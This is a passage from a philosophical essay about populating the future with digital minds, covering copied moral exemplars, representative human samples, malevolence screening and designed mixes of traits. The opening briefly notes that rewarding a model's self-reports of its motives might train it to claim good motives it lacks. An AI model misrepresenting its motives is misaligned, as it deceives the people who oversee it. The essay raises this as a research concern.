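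Rusnak and Seals admit that nobody knows whether a model's account of its motives is genuine or just its best guess at what a reflective person would say. Rewarding such accounts might therefore train a model to claim good motives it doesn't have. Their method also needs a list of virtues, and exemplarism's main advantage is that it doesn't need one. Emulation has neither problem, at least in principle, because it copies whatever produces the exemplar's behaviour, including her motives.

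### What studies of exemplars have found

Early evidence about exemplars came from case studies, such as Anne Colby and William Damon's *Some Do Care* (1992). *Finding the Silver Lining in Every Cloud*, an unpublished conference paper by Walker and Tomczyk (2018), concludes from these cases that hopefulness and forgiveness are important. It also summarises a more systematic study that Walker published with Jeremy Frimer in 2007. That study compared people honoured for risking their lives in a single rescue with people honoured for long-term caring work. Each was matched with a comparison participant who had no such award. Everyone told their life story in a long interview, which the researchers coded for themes.

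Both kinds of exemplar described more secure relationships in childhood and mentioned almost three times as many people who had helped them. Their stories contained 66% more episodes in which something bad led to something good, and 51% fewer in which something good turned bad. Walker and Tomczyk concede that the interviews cannot show whether exemplars had better childhoods or just remember them more positively. An emulation would have the same memories either way, but the makers of a designed mind would need to know in order to decide whether to give it a happy upbringing or a tendency to interpret events positively.

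Rhoads and colleagues used questionnaires and a larger sample, comparing 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others with 207 controls. Of the altruists, 132 had given a kidney to a stranger. The rest had given a kidney to someone they named, donated part of their liver or their bone marrow, won a medal for a heroic rescue, or done humanitarian work for organisations such as Doctors Without Borders.

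Honesty-humility, which is roughly an unwillingness to exploit others for personal gain, distinguished the groups from the controls most consistently. Five of the six groups scored higher on it, and the sixth, the liver donors, had only 12 members. Four groups also reported less personal distress in emergencies. No other questionnaire measure distinguished more than three of the groups.

In a further test, 217 of the altruists and 58 of the controls made choices about money. They imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and decided how much they would give up for people at various places on it. Most people give up less for those further down, and researchers describe the decline with the formula

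*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

where *N* is the person's place on the list, *v* is the amount given up for them, *V*₀ is the starting amount and *k* is the rate at which generosity falls. Suppose *V*₀ is $90 (these figures are invented). Someone with a *k* of 0.05 would give up $15 for the hundredth person, while someone with a *k* of 0.01 would give up $45. Kidney donors of both kinds, liver donors and aid workers all had lower rates than the controls. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that altruists are not better people all round, but "only less selfish".

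Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, came to a similar conclusion about moral beliefs when they compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 controls. The donors cared more about preventing harm, and each additional point on the harm scale roughly doubled the odds that somebody was a donor. They also agreed more strongly that we should help people impartially, even at a cost to ourselves. But the two groups did not differ detectably on fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, or on how willing they were to harm some people in order to help more. With only 119 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

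A population of copied kidney donors would therefore probably be kind to strangers and fairly ordinary in other ways. There is no evidence that its judges would be unusually fair or its accountants unusually careful. This leaves open whether such kindness is enough for a society to function, and whether moral saints have good lives, which the philosopher Susan Wolf doubts.

### Exemplars differ and disagree

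Zagzebski cites research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that distinguishes just, brave and caring exemplars. These are not always the same people. Someone who would run into a burning house might not manage to visit a sick neighbour every week for ten years. In Walker and Frimer's interviews, the caring exemplars told more optimistic life stories than the brave ones, perhaps because many of the brave exemplars' rescues had ended tragically. A planner who asked for "the best person" would have to say what that person should be best at, and that would require some of the theorising that copying seemed to avoid.

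Exemplars also have different reasons for what they do. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who become vegetarian by their own choice, points out that extraordinary altruists give motives ranging from religious faith to explicit utilitarianism. A devout kidney donor and a utilitarian one may well disagree about euthanasia, or about whether to break a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. If the planner copies one of them a billion times because of the donation, it will also settle these unrelated questions for a whole civilisation.

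Running many different exemplars avoids this. They would argue with one another, and a new mind would hear more than one answer to a hard question. But if the planner had chosen them all for the same kind of deed, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### The cost of choosing the wrong person

Suppose the planner has a test of goodness with a reliability of 0.6, meaning that real differences in goodness account for 60% of the variation in scores, and luck and measurement error account for the rest. One candidate scores 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a million scores that high.

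She is probably not quite as good as her score, because people with extreme scores have usually had some luck. If we measure true goodness in its own standard deviations, the best estimate of hers is the score multiplied by the square root of the reliability:

√0.6 × 4.75 ≈ 3.7

The standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. A true level of 3.7 is still outstanding, but about one person in 9,000 reaches it, rather than one in a million. Her true level has a 95% chance of being between about 2.4 and 4.9, and roughly one person in 130 reaches the bottom of that range. This all assumes that true goodness follows a bell curve too, which nobody can easily check so far from the average.

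Making a billion copies of her does not reduce the uncertainty. If she scored well partly because she is good at flattering examiners, every copy will be good at it too. If the planner chooses 100 people with the same score and copies each of them ten million times, the errors in their scores will tend to cancel out. The expected average is still 3.7, but its uncertainty falls to 0.63 / √100, or about 0.06. The planner would not have to accept lower scores, because about 8,000 people alive today would score at least 4.75.

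The errors cancel this well only if they are independent. If the test rewards flattery, it will have overrated many of the 100 for the same reason. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure) between any two exemplars.

| Number of exemplars | Uncertainty, independent errors | Uncertainty, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
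| 100 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Even this fairly weak correlation removes most of the benefit of using more than ten exemplars. At that point, the planner would do better to find people through several unrelated methods. Giving each candidate more tests would also help. Four tests, each with a reliability of 0.6 and unrelated errors, have a combined reliability of about 0.86, which reduces the uncertainty about a single person from 0.63 to 0.38.

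Choosing many exemplars also makes some mistakes almost certain. Of the 100, two or three will probably have a true level below 2.4, and each will have ten million copies. A planner who copies only one person will probably avoid a mistake of that size, but if the planner does make one, only copies of that person will be there to notice it.

### Would the copies behave like the original?

Situationists argue that behaviour depends much less on stable traits than we tend to think, and much more on circumstances, such as whether people are in a hurry or whether anyone else is helping. If they are right, a planner who copies a hero may be copying someone with ordinary traits who happened to be nearby when help was needed. Rhoads and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier research attributes heroism mainly to context.

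They reply that stable traits matter most in unfamiliar situations without strong norms. Hardly anyone gives a kidney to a stranger, so people who do it are not just doing what is expected of them. Their own results support this. Jumping into a river is very different from spending months arranging an operation, and if character made little difference, it would be odd to find unusually unselfish people in both groups.

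Brain research gives the reply some further support, which matters because an emulation would copy the brain. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* reports brain scans of people who had given a kidney to a stranger, taken while they waited for pain themselves and while they watched a stranger wait for it. In one brain region, their responses to the two situations were more alike than those of controls, even before anyone asked them to empathise. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review, reports that these donors also have a larger right amygdala, a region involved in responding to other people's fear. But another review, *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, found mixed results for the amygdala, so measuring it would not be a sound way to choose exemplars.

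An important limitation of the studies of altruists is that the researchers tested people after they had acted. Giving away a kidney might make somebody less selfish, or at least lead her to see herself that way. Rhoads and colleagues think this is unlikely, since altruists usually insist that they are nothing special and that anyone would have done the same. To rule it out, researchers would have to follow hundreds of thousands or even millions of people for ten years or more and wait for a few to do something extraordinary. The order matters less to the planner than to psychologists, because the planner could scan the donor after the operation, when she would have the trait whether or not donating had caused it.

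Traits also leave a lot unexplained. Rhoads and colleagues built a statistical model to tell altruists from controls. When an altruist was paired with a control, the model gave the altruist the higher score about 76% of the time. That is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but circumstances could still matter a lot.

An emulation would at least not need to relive the exemplar's childhood, since it would start with the character that her childhood helped to form. But it would also start with her painful memories. Walker and Tomczyk report that a disproportionate number of the caring exemplars had lost a child, and seemed to have coped by finding some meaning in the loss. If the planner copied one of them a billion times, a billion minds would grieve for the same child. Removing the memory might be merciful, but it might also remove part of what made her so caring, and nobody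 knows how large a part.

The more serious worry is that the exemplars' virtues may not suit the copies' circumstances. A copy of a woman who donated a kidney will live in a world where nobody has kidneys and every stranger she meets may be another copy of her. Zagzebski allows that a person may face circumstances no exemplar has ever been in, and every copy would be in that position. Practical wisdom is supposed to help people in new situations, but human exemplars have only shown that they can handle new situations in human life.

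The planner could find out more by experiment. Psychologists can never put the same person in the same situation twice with only one detail changed, but this would be easy with emulations. The planner could see how an exemplar behaves when she is powerful, frightened or certain that nobody is watching, and choose somebody else if she behaves badly. But each trial copy would be a person too, so it might be wrong to deliberately frighten a hundred copies of a kind woman to see whether she stays kind.

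### Reputation and goodness

A search for exemplars would probably begin with famous people, and fame may depend more on reputation than on goodness. Unusually good people may be harder to find than others, because people high in honesty-humility tend not to seek attention. The altruists' habit of saying that they are nothing special could also hurt their chances of being chosen.

Electing the exemplars would not solve this problem. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each cultural region could choose its exemplars democratically, which would be fairer than letting one company choose for everybody. But voters would know most candidates only through the media, and would probably prefer those who shared their opinions. The Americans whom Rhoads and colleagues surveyed also associated extraordinary altruism with being outgoing and agreeable, so they might pass over a shy, awkward donor for someone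 with better manners. The same people were right about five of the six traits of Miss America contestants, so they were not bad judges of people in general, but those contestants' personalities are presumably easier to see on television.

The problem is worse for historical figures. Nobody can scan Confucius or Francis of Assisi, so a planner could only imitate them from texts. Admirers wrote many of those texts, so the imitations would reflect the men's reputations and might not match their actual characters.

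The best reply is to select people for deeds that require sacrifice and bring little fame, such as giving a kidney to an anonymous stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites estimates of about 4,000 such donations in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022, so there would be plenty of candidates. Surgeons turn away people who are too ill to donate, so the planner would need to consider other deeds as well to avoid missing good people. It could also consult people who have known the candidates for years and have nothing to gain from praising them.

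Deeds like giving away a kidney are good evidence of moral character partly because nobody has had much to gain from faking them. Once people learn that such deeds can get them copied ten million times, some will do them for that reason. The planner should therefore consider only what candidates did before anyone heard of the plan.

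## What would a population copied from average human psychology be like?

Copying exemplars requires somebody to decide who is unusually good. A planner who distrusts that judgement might copy ordinary people instead, since they at least have long experience of living together. The planner could run many copies of one average mind or copy a representative sample of humanity. The first option is harder than it sounds because hardly anybody has an average mind.

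### Nobody is average

Suppose the planner measures ten traits and counts people as average on a trait if they fall within the middle 30% of the population. If the traits are independent, the share of people who are average on all ten is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

or about six in a million.

The US Air Force had a similar problem with bodies. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) searched the records of 4,063 flying personnel for men who were roughly average on ten measurements used in designing clothes. On most of the measurements, about a quarter to a third of the men qualified. Of the 1,055 men of about average height, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those also had an average sleeve length. Only two men were roughly average on the first nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth. Daniels then checked 100 measurements of one of these two men, and only 62 fell within the middle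 40% of the population.

Tall men tend to have long arms, so a man who is average in one body measurement is more likely to be average in others. If the measurements had been independent, about six men would have passed the first five tests, but 28 did. The broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality are probably less closely related than height and arm length, so for the same number of traits, average personalities should be even rarer than average bodies.

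Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, consider a looser standard, which defines a typical personality as one within a standard deviation of the mean on each of the "Big Five" dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They say that possibly nobody would qualify. But if the five dimensions are independent and follow bell curves, about 15% of people would. The table shows how much the answer depends on the standard.

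| Standard | Share of people who meet it |
|---|---|
| Middle 68% on 5 traits | 15% |
| Middle 30% on 5 traits | 0.24% |
| Middle 30% on 10 traits | 6 in a million |
| Middle 68% on 30 traits | 11 in a million |

The last row uses 30 traits because one standard questionnaire divides the Big Five into that many narrower traits. These traits overlap, so the true share would be higher than 11 in a million, but still small.

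Six in a million is nearly 50,000 people worldwide, so the planner could find one and scan her. She would still have a sex, a native language, a religion or lack of one, and a particular set of memories, none of which has an average. All her copies would share these characteristics, so a billion of them might have Tagalog as their native language and memories of the same brother.

Copying a psychologically average person would have one large advantage. If she is no more callous than most people, the population would start without any psychopaths. Daniels complained that a door built for the average man makes the taller half of the population stoop. A population of copies would avoid this problem because the same design would fit everyone, but it would also start without anyone exceptional.

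Dietrich and colleagues report that researchers increasingly see human variation as an advantage to groups. People who are excellent at science or persuasion may be very poor at making decisions or caring for others, and groups usually solve hard problems better than individuals do. This is a reason to copy a sample of human minds rather than an average one, but it does not show that the present human proportions are the best. A planner designing a mix would have to address that question.

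### The case for a representative sample

Choosing successors by lottery would be fair to people alive today, because each would have the same chance of being copied and no company or government could fill the future with people it admired. Many countries choose juries by lot for similar reasons. But the copies might reasonably care more about whether their neighbours were kind.

A lottery also does not require a correct theory of goodness. A sample contains many mistaken people, but they are mistaken about different things and often argue with one another.

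The best argument for copying a sample of ordinary people is probably that such people have already run societies that work. Human courts, markets and hospitals developed among people who are sometimes lazy or dishonest, and they include protections against both. Nobody has seen a society of exemplars or designed minds. The human record also includes slavery and two world wars, and it comes entirely from people who had bodies, grew old and could not copy themselves. A planner should therefore treat it as useful but incomplete evidence about how copies of ordinary people would behave.

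The planner also needs a large sample. Suppose the planner creates ten billion successors by making ten million copies of each of 1,000 people. The figures in the previous section imply that roughly one American in 80,000 has donated a kidney to a stranger. If that rate held everywhere, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including such a donor. The planner would need to scan about 240,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

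Small samples can also make rare kinds of people much too common. If one person in a million would make a capable tyrant, a population of ten billion should contain about 10,000 of them. A sample of 1,000 people will almost certainly include none, but if it does include one, a population of ten billion copied from that sample will contain ten million.

Dietrich and colleagues object to reproducing human psychology in machines at all. They think a mind like ours could suffer and would probably fear death, and that people would find it natural to treat such minds as slaves. They also see no need for such minds, since humans are not in short supply. A planner choosing successors to take over from humanity can answer this last point, because humans would then be in short supply. Slavery is also less likely if the copies run their own society. But the copies could still suffer, and knowing that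 ten million similar minds exist may not do much to ease their fear of death.

### How ordinary people cooperate

Economists have used a public goods game to study how people vary in their willingness to cooperate. *The determinants of trust* describes a version for large representative samples in six OECD countries. Four players each received 10 units of money and decided how much to put into a joint project. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four.

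Each unit a player contributed therefore returned only 0.4 to that player and 0.4 to each of the others. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 16. If three contributed everything and the fourth nothing, the fourth finished with 22 and the others with 12 each. A player who cared only about money would contribute nothing, and four such players would finish with 10 each.

A player who contributes nothing might be selfish, or might be willing to give but expect the others to be selfish. According to *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, the economist Urs Fischbacher and his co-authors developed a version of the game to sort people by their preferences. Players say in advance how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* used eleven sliders, one for each average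 from 0 to 10. The researchers could pick one group member at random and use that person's answers to calculate real payments, which gave players a reason to answer honestly.

The method separates free riders, who give nothing regardless of what others do, from conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, classified the people in its sham-treatment group as 53.6% conditional cooperators, 21.4% free riders and 25% others. A group of only 28 people could produce these percentages, so the decimals are not reliable. But the percentages suggest that many people are conditionally generous and will do their share if they think others are doing theirs.

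This willingness can fade. *Nudge for (the Public) Good* reports that when people play repeatedly, contributions usually start at 40–60% of what players have and then decline quickly. In the sham group, the average contribution fell from 4.93 in the first round to 3.14 in the tenth. Players were too optimistic at first about what others would give, and their estimates fell from 6.18 to 3.11.

In a simplified model, a quarter of players never give anything and the rest match the previous round's average. If contributions start at 5, they fall by a quarter each round and reach about 0.4 in the tenth. Real contributions fall more slowly, perhaps because some people keep giving regardless of what others give.

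Now suppose the planner copies one conditional cooperator. If she matches exactly what others give, her copies will keep contributing 5 forever. But if she is a little cautious and gives only 90% of what others gave in the previous round, contributions will still fall to about 1.9 by the tenth round. Copying one person gets rid of the free riders, but a small quirk in that person can then matter a great deal.

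These games leave out most of what keeps people cooperating in ordinary life, such as friendship, reputation and tax enforcement. With these in place, the same sorts of people who stop contributing in a laboratory pay for roads and fire brigades. A planner who copied a sample of humanity would therefore be wise to copy some of its institutions too.

### Cruelty and dangerous personalities

A sample would also include people who enjoy hurting others. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* describes four "dark" traits that psychologists often study together. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, and narcissistic people have an inflated sense of their own importance. Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, while sadism means taking pleasure in other people's pain. People high in one of these traits tend to be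 high in the others, so a general tendency to malevolence may underlie them all.

Psychopathy has the most useful prevalence figures, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. The estimate was 1.2% in studies using the standard Psychopathy Checklist or one of its versions, which trained raters complete after an interview, and 5.4% in studies using other measures, mostly self-report questionnaires.

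The combined estimate also varied with the people sampled, from 1.9% for ordinary community samples to 8.1% for university students and 12.9% for three samples of managers and other workers in particular organisations. The last figure rests on only 668 people, so it is weak evidence about managers.

Other surveys give lower figures. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) found a rate of 0.6% among 638 people in British households, even with a cut-off that other researchers treat as the lower threshold for "subclinical" psychopathy. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to the personality scores of 682 people and concluded that about 0.55% of Spanish adults have clinical psychopathy and 1.65% a subclinical form.

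| Estimate | Prevalence | Number among ten billion successors |
|---|---|---|
| Sanz-García and colleagues, Spanish adults, clinical | 0.55% | 55 million |
| British households | 0.6% | 60 million |
| Sanz-García and colleagues, Psychopathy Checklist studies | 1.2% | 120 million |
| Sanz-García and colleagues, community samples | 1.9% | 190 million |
| Sanz-García and colleagues, all studies | 4.5% | 450 million |

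One per cent is a reasonable working figure for the share of people who are highly psychopathic, and it would mean 100 million such successors. But that figure depends on where researchers set the cut-off, which is fairly arbitrary. *What is malevolence?* stresses that dark traits lie on a continuum, so someone just below the cut-off is hardly any safer than someone just above it.

Milder forms of cruelty are much more common. *Cruelty in the Everyday* (2025), a review of more than 85 studies, covers sadism in online trolling, workplace bullying and pleasure at other people's misfortunes. In a survey of more than 37,000 people cited in *What is malevolence?*, over 16% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. That sample may well be unusual, and people sometimes agree with extreme statements they would never act on. Still, few people care about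 strangers as much as they care about themselves, or feel much compassion for political enemies. Most people are a mixture of cruelty and kindness, and someone who enjoys a rival's humiliation may also drive a neighbour to hospital.

How much damage malevolent people do depends on how much power they get. Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and think people with dark traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders because they want power more and are sometimes better at getting it. They acknowledge that political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more of the harm than personality, and that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did terrible things. Even so, the planner would copy followers as well as leaders. Dietrich and colleagues wonder whether a society that stopped promoting immoral people, and stopped enthusiastically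 obeying them, would still be recognisably human.

Digital successors might also lose the protection that death has long provided against tyrants. Althaus and Baumann warn that a dictator who had uploaded his mind could rule permanently.

### Screening the sample

One compromise is to exclude the most dangerous people from the sample. Althaus and Baumann recommend developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, and giving them to candidates for positions such as head of government. A planner could give the same tests to everyone drawn in the lottery.

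To use invented figures, suppose the lottery draws 100,000 people, 1,000 of them highly malevolent, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. It would reject 900 malevolent people and 4,950 others. The malevolent share of those remaining would fall from 1% to about 0.11%, so a population of ten billion copied from them would contain about 11 million malevolent people instead of 100 million.

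More than four fifths of the people rejected would be harmless. That error rate would be intolerable if the test were used to imprison people, but being left out of a scanning programme is a much smaller loss. The errors matter more if they fall mainly on one group. Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people tend to have less of certain forms of empathy but are no more malevolent than average. A test that relied on those forms of empathy could exclude many autistic people, while a charming psychopath who reads others well might pass.

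Asking people about their ideals would not help much either. *What is malevolence?* points out that dark traits are compatible with sincere moral beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism, and Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons.

Screening would also do very little to reduce ordinary unkindness. If malevolence follows a bell curve, removing the worst 1% of people lowers the average by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and removing the worst 10% lowers it by about 0.2. Each further cut relies more on the planner's own view of what a good person is, which a lottery was supposed to make unnecessary, until the sample becomes a designed mix.

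I think a light screen is still worth having.

Screening the sample removes people who could do more harm than anyone else in it, and a planner can identify at least some of them without deciding what goodness is.

### Whose average?

Most of these findings come from a small part of humanity. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal, and seven of the samples consisted of university students. For the Spanish study, psychology students recruited their own relatives and friends. A planner who built an average mind from research like this would get the psychology of a fairly prosperous Westerner.

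The combined studies showed no significant difference in psychopathy between countries. But they compared North America with Europe and Australia, so we can infer little from them about Nigeria or Bangladesh.

A worldwide lottery would avoid this problem, because the planner could copy people without first describing them. More than a third of the originals would come from India and China, and fewer than one in twenty from the United States. The planner would still have to decide whether to include small children and people with dementia, who are as much a part of humanity as anyone else.

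The lottery would also preserve the opinions of its time. A sample taken in 1700 would have included many people who saw nothing wrong with slavery, and some opinions common today may turn out to be just as bad. Copies could change their minds, as people did about slavery, but they might do so more slowly if the older generation never died.

Finally, the planner should not scan anyone who refuses, and those who agree may be more adventurous than their neighbours, less religious or more afraid of dying. If few people volunteered in some countries, the planner could make extra copies of those who did, much as pollsters give more weight to groups that rarely answer the phone. That would correct the number of copies from each country, but the kinds of people who refused would still be missing.

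## What would a designed mix of traits add?

A lottery copies humanity's traits in their present proportions, which nobody chose for how well they work. A planner who set the proportions deliberately might do better, since the value of a trait often depends on how many others have it. For example, one person who doubts everything may save a group from a serious mistake, but a group with ten such people may never reach a decision.

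Biologists call this frequency dependence, and their standard example is the sex ratio. When males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. Neither sex is better regardless of the ratio, and a population bred to contain only one would die out.

If temperaments work similarly, the planner should choose a distribution of traits rather than look for the best individual to copy. This is a practical argument for variety, separate from any value variety may have in itself.

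### Bold and careful minds

Suppose that minds work in pairs and that each is either bold or careful. A bold mind and a careful one together produce 3 units of something useful, because the bold one has ideas and the careful one checks them. Two careful minds produce 2 units, and two bold minds produce 1 (these figures are invented). A planner who could create only one kind of mind should make every mind careful.

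Now let *p* be the share of bold minds, and let pairs form at random. A pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), all careful with probability (1 − *p*)² and all bold with probability *p*². The average output of a pair is therefore

3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2 × (1 − *p*)² + 1 × *p*² = 2 + 2*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest, at 2.33, when a third of the minds are bold. A population with that share of bold minds produces a sixth more than a population with none, even though bold minds are the worst ones to copy a billion times.

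Random pairing wastes some of this potential, because many bold minds still meet each other. A planner who could assign partners could make half of the minds bold and give each a careful partner, and every pair would produce 3. If minds chose their own partners and preferred their own kind, the same population would produce an average of only 1.5 per pair.

| Share of bold minds | Random pairs | Best assigned pairs | Like with like |
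|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One third | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Half | 2.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best share of bold minds is a third, a half or none, depending on how minds form pairs. A planner therefore cannot choose the best mix without predicting the institutions that will shape this pairing, and those institutions may change long after the minds are running.

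The minds' own choices also matter. Suppose partners split their output equally and each mind picks its own temperament. If pairs form at random and a share *p* of the minds are bold, a bold mind can expect 1.5 − *p* units and a careful one 1 + 0.5*p*. These are equal when *p* is one third, so self-interest would lead the population to the best mix. But if the bold partner in a mixed pair takes 2 of the 3 units, minds do better by being bold until two thirds of them are. Average output per pair is then back to 2 units, the same as if every mind were careful.

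### Stubborn geologists and greedy chemists

Philosophers of science have studied a real version of this problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents, and most geologists rejected continental drift. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) suggests that geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence at the time made their choice unreasonable.

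Kitcher's model has a group of chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* chemists working on it is

*P*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *P* is its chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* chemists in all, the number who should use the better method is

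*n* = (*kN* + ln *P*₁ − ln *P*₂) / 2*k*

In an invented example, there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and *P* is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. If the chemists all judge the methods on their merits, they all choose the better one, and the group has a 60% chance of success. The formula assigns 57 chemists to the better method and 43 to the other, which raises the chance to 83%.

Chemists who only wanted to win a prize would come close to this. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive. In the example, chemists would keep switching until 72 were using the better method and 28 the other, giving the group an 81% chance of success. He credits the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio with influencing this idea.

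Self-interest works less well if a method needs a critical mass of workers, because nobody gains by being the first to switch to it and a large group may stay stuck on another method. Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can move their whole staff at once. A planner might similarly need to create unusual minds in groups, since a single maverick among millions could achieve very little.

But Kitcher's chemists all have the same character. A billion copies of one ambitious chemist would divide the work just as well, because each copy would avoid the crowded method. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) distinguishes epistemic coordination, where people work on different things, from cognitive diversity, where they have different ways of deciding what to work on. Only a benefit from cognitive diversity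 would be a reason to create different kinds of mind.

### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated scientists who do differ in this way. It represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares, each a possible approach. A square's height was the importance of what a scientist would discover there, and the grid was flat except for two hills. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, while "mavericks" avoided those squares.

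A population of 400 followers explored only 17% of the squares on the hills. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to explore more. But a population of 400 mavericks explored 90%, which seems to favour making many copies of one maverick. Weisberg and Muldoon still recommended a mix because they thought mavericks would need more resources, since they can borrow less equipment and background research from colleagues. Their simulation did not include this difference.

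Alexander and colleagues inspected the program and found that it did not do what the paper described. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was more important than their own. The program also sent them to squares of equal importance, so on flat ground most of them moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. With the error corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. The mavericks made discoveries of their own but did not help the followers.

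Other models give a mix more support. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the result that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's alternative model, explorers and followers do benefit from dividing the work, though with a restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduces Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language but finds that small changes to the agents' rules make an important difference. Kitcher's model may be fragile too, since Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions changes its behaviour qualitatively.

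One wrong symbol in a program can create much of the case for a mixed group of 400 simulated scientists, so nobody is close to calculating the right proportions of traits for a billion minds.

### Can a varied group beat the best?

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for cognitive diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated agents looked for high values by checking three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 places, and moving whenever they found a higher value. In a group, each agent started where the previous one had got stuck.

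Hong and Page ranked every possible agent and compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. The random groups reached a higher average value, 94.5 against 92.6 when agents could look up to 12 places ahead and 96.1 against 93.5 when they could look up to 20. The best agents tended to use similar distances, so they got stuck in the same places. In groups of 20, the random groups' lead shrank from about 2 points to about 1.

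Hong and Page also proved that a large enough group drawn at random from a large enough pool of agents will beat the pool's top performers. They assumed that no agent always finds the best solution, that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one agent, and that one agent is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, the top performers in a large enough pool will all be copies of that one agent.

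In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Abigail Thompson corrects an error in the theorem and calls the corrected version trivial because it does little more than restate its assumptions. She also points out that an employer could apply it only by making large numbers of clones of each job applicant. That is a strong objection to using the theorem in hiring, but a planner with emulations could make those clones.

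Her other main objection still applies. In the theorem, many copies of an agent do no better than one because they cannot divide the work. Thompson says that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall. Ten copies of a sensible house painter would take different walls, but they might all miss the damp patch that the original would have missed, because copies of one mind have much more trouble correcting one another's blind spots than sharing out labour.

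Thompson also reproduced the experiment and tried groups of agents that were as different as possible. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributes the original result to randomness rather than diversity. If she is right, the experiment supports choosing minds at random at least as much as it supports designing a mix.

Another problem with the experiment is that Hong and Page gave every point a random value, so an agent could learn nothing about one point from the points around it, and no agent could develop expertise. Most real problems are less chaotic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence about when it does.

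### Would one versatile mind do?

In a footnote, Weisberg and Muldoon observe that a mixed population is equivalent to a uniform population whose members vary their strategies. This is a serious challenge to the idea of a designed mix. In the example of bold and careful minds, a billion identical minds could each act boldly at random a third of the time, and the average pair would still produce 2.33. If partners could talk first and toss a coin to decide who would be bold, every pair would produce 3, and no mix does better than that.

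A mix of traits is useful only to the extent that minds cannot change their traits to suit the job. Humans can adapt this way up to a point. A timid man can chair an angry meeting, but it exhausts him, and he may do it badly. Digital minds might switch more easily, especially if they could edit themselves.

Blind spots are harder to correct, because people can't choose to notice what they miss. Educating the copies differently might help, and education is easier to correct than temperament. But if the person being copied tends to dismiss criticism, the copies may do the same in every profession. The argument for a designed mix is strongest for differences in attention and judgement, and fairly weak for roles that one versatile person could learn.

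### What is best for each and what is good for all

Human parents may face a version of the planner's problem before anyone builds a successor. In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) expect gene editing to force some choices between what is best for each child and what is good for everyone. They still think society should generally defer to parents' informed choices.

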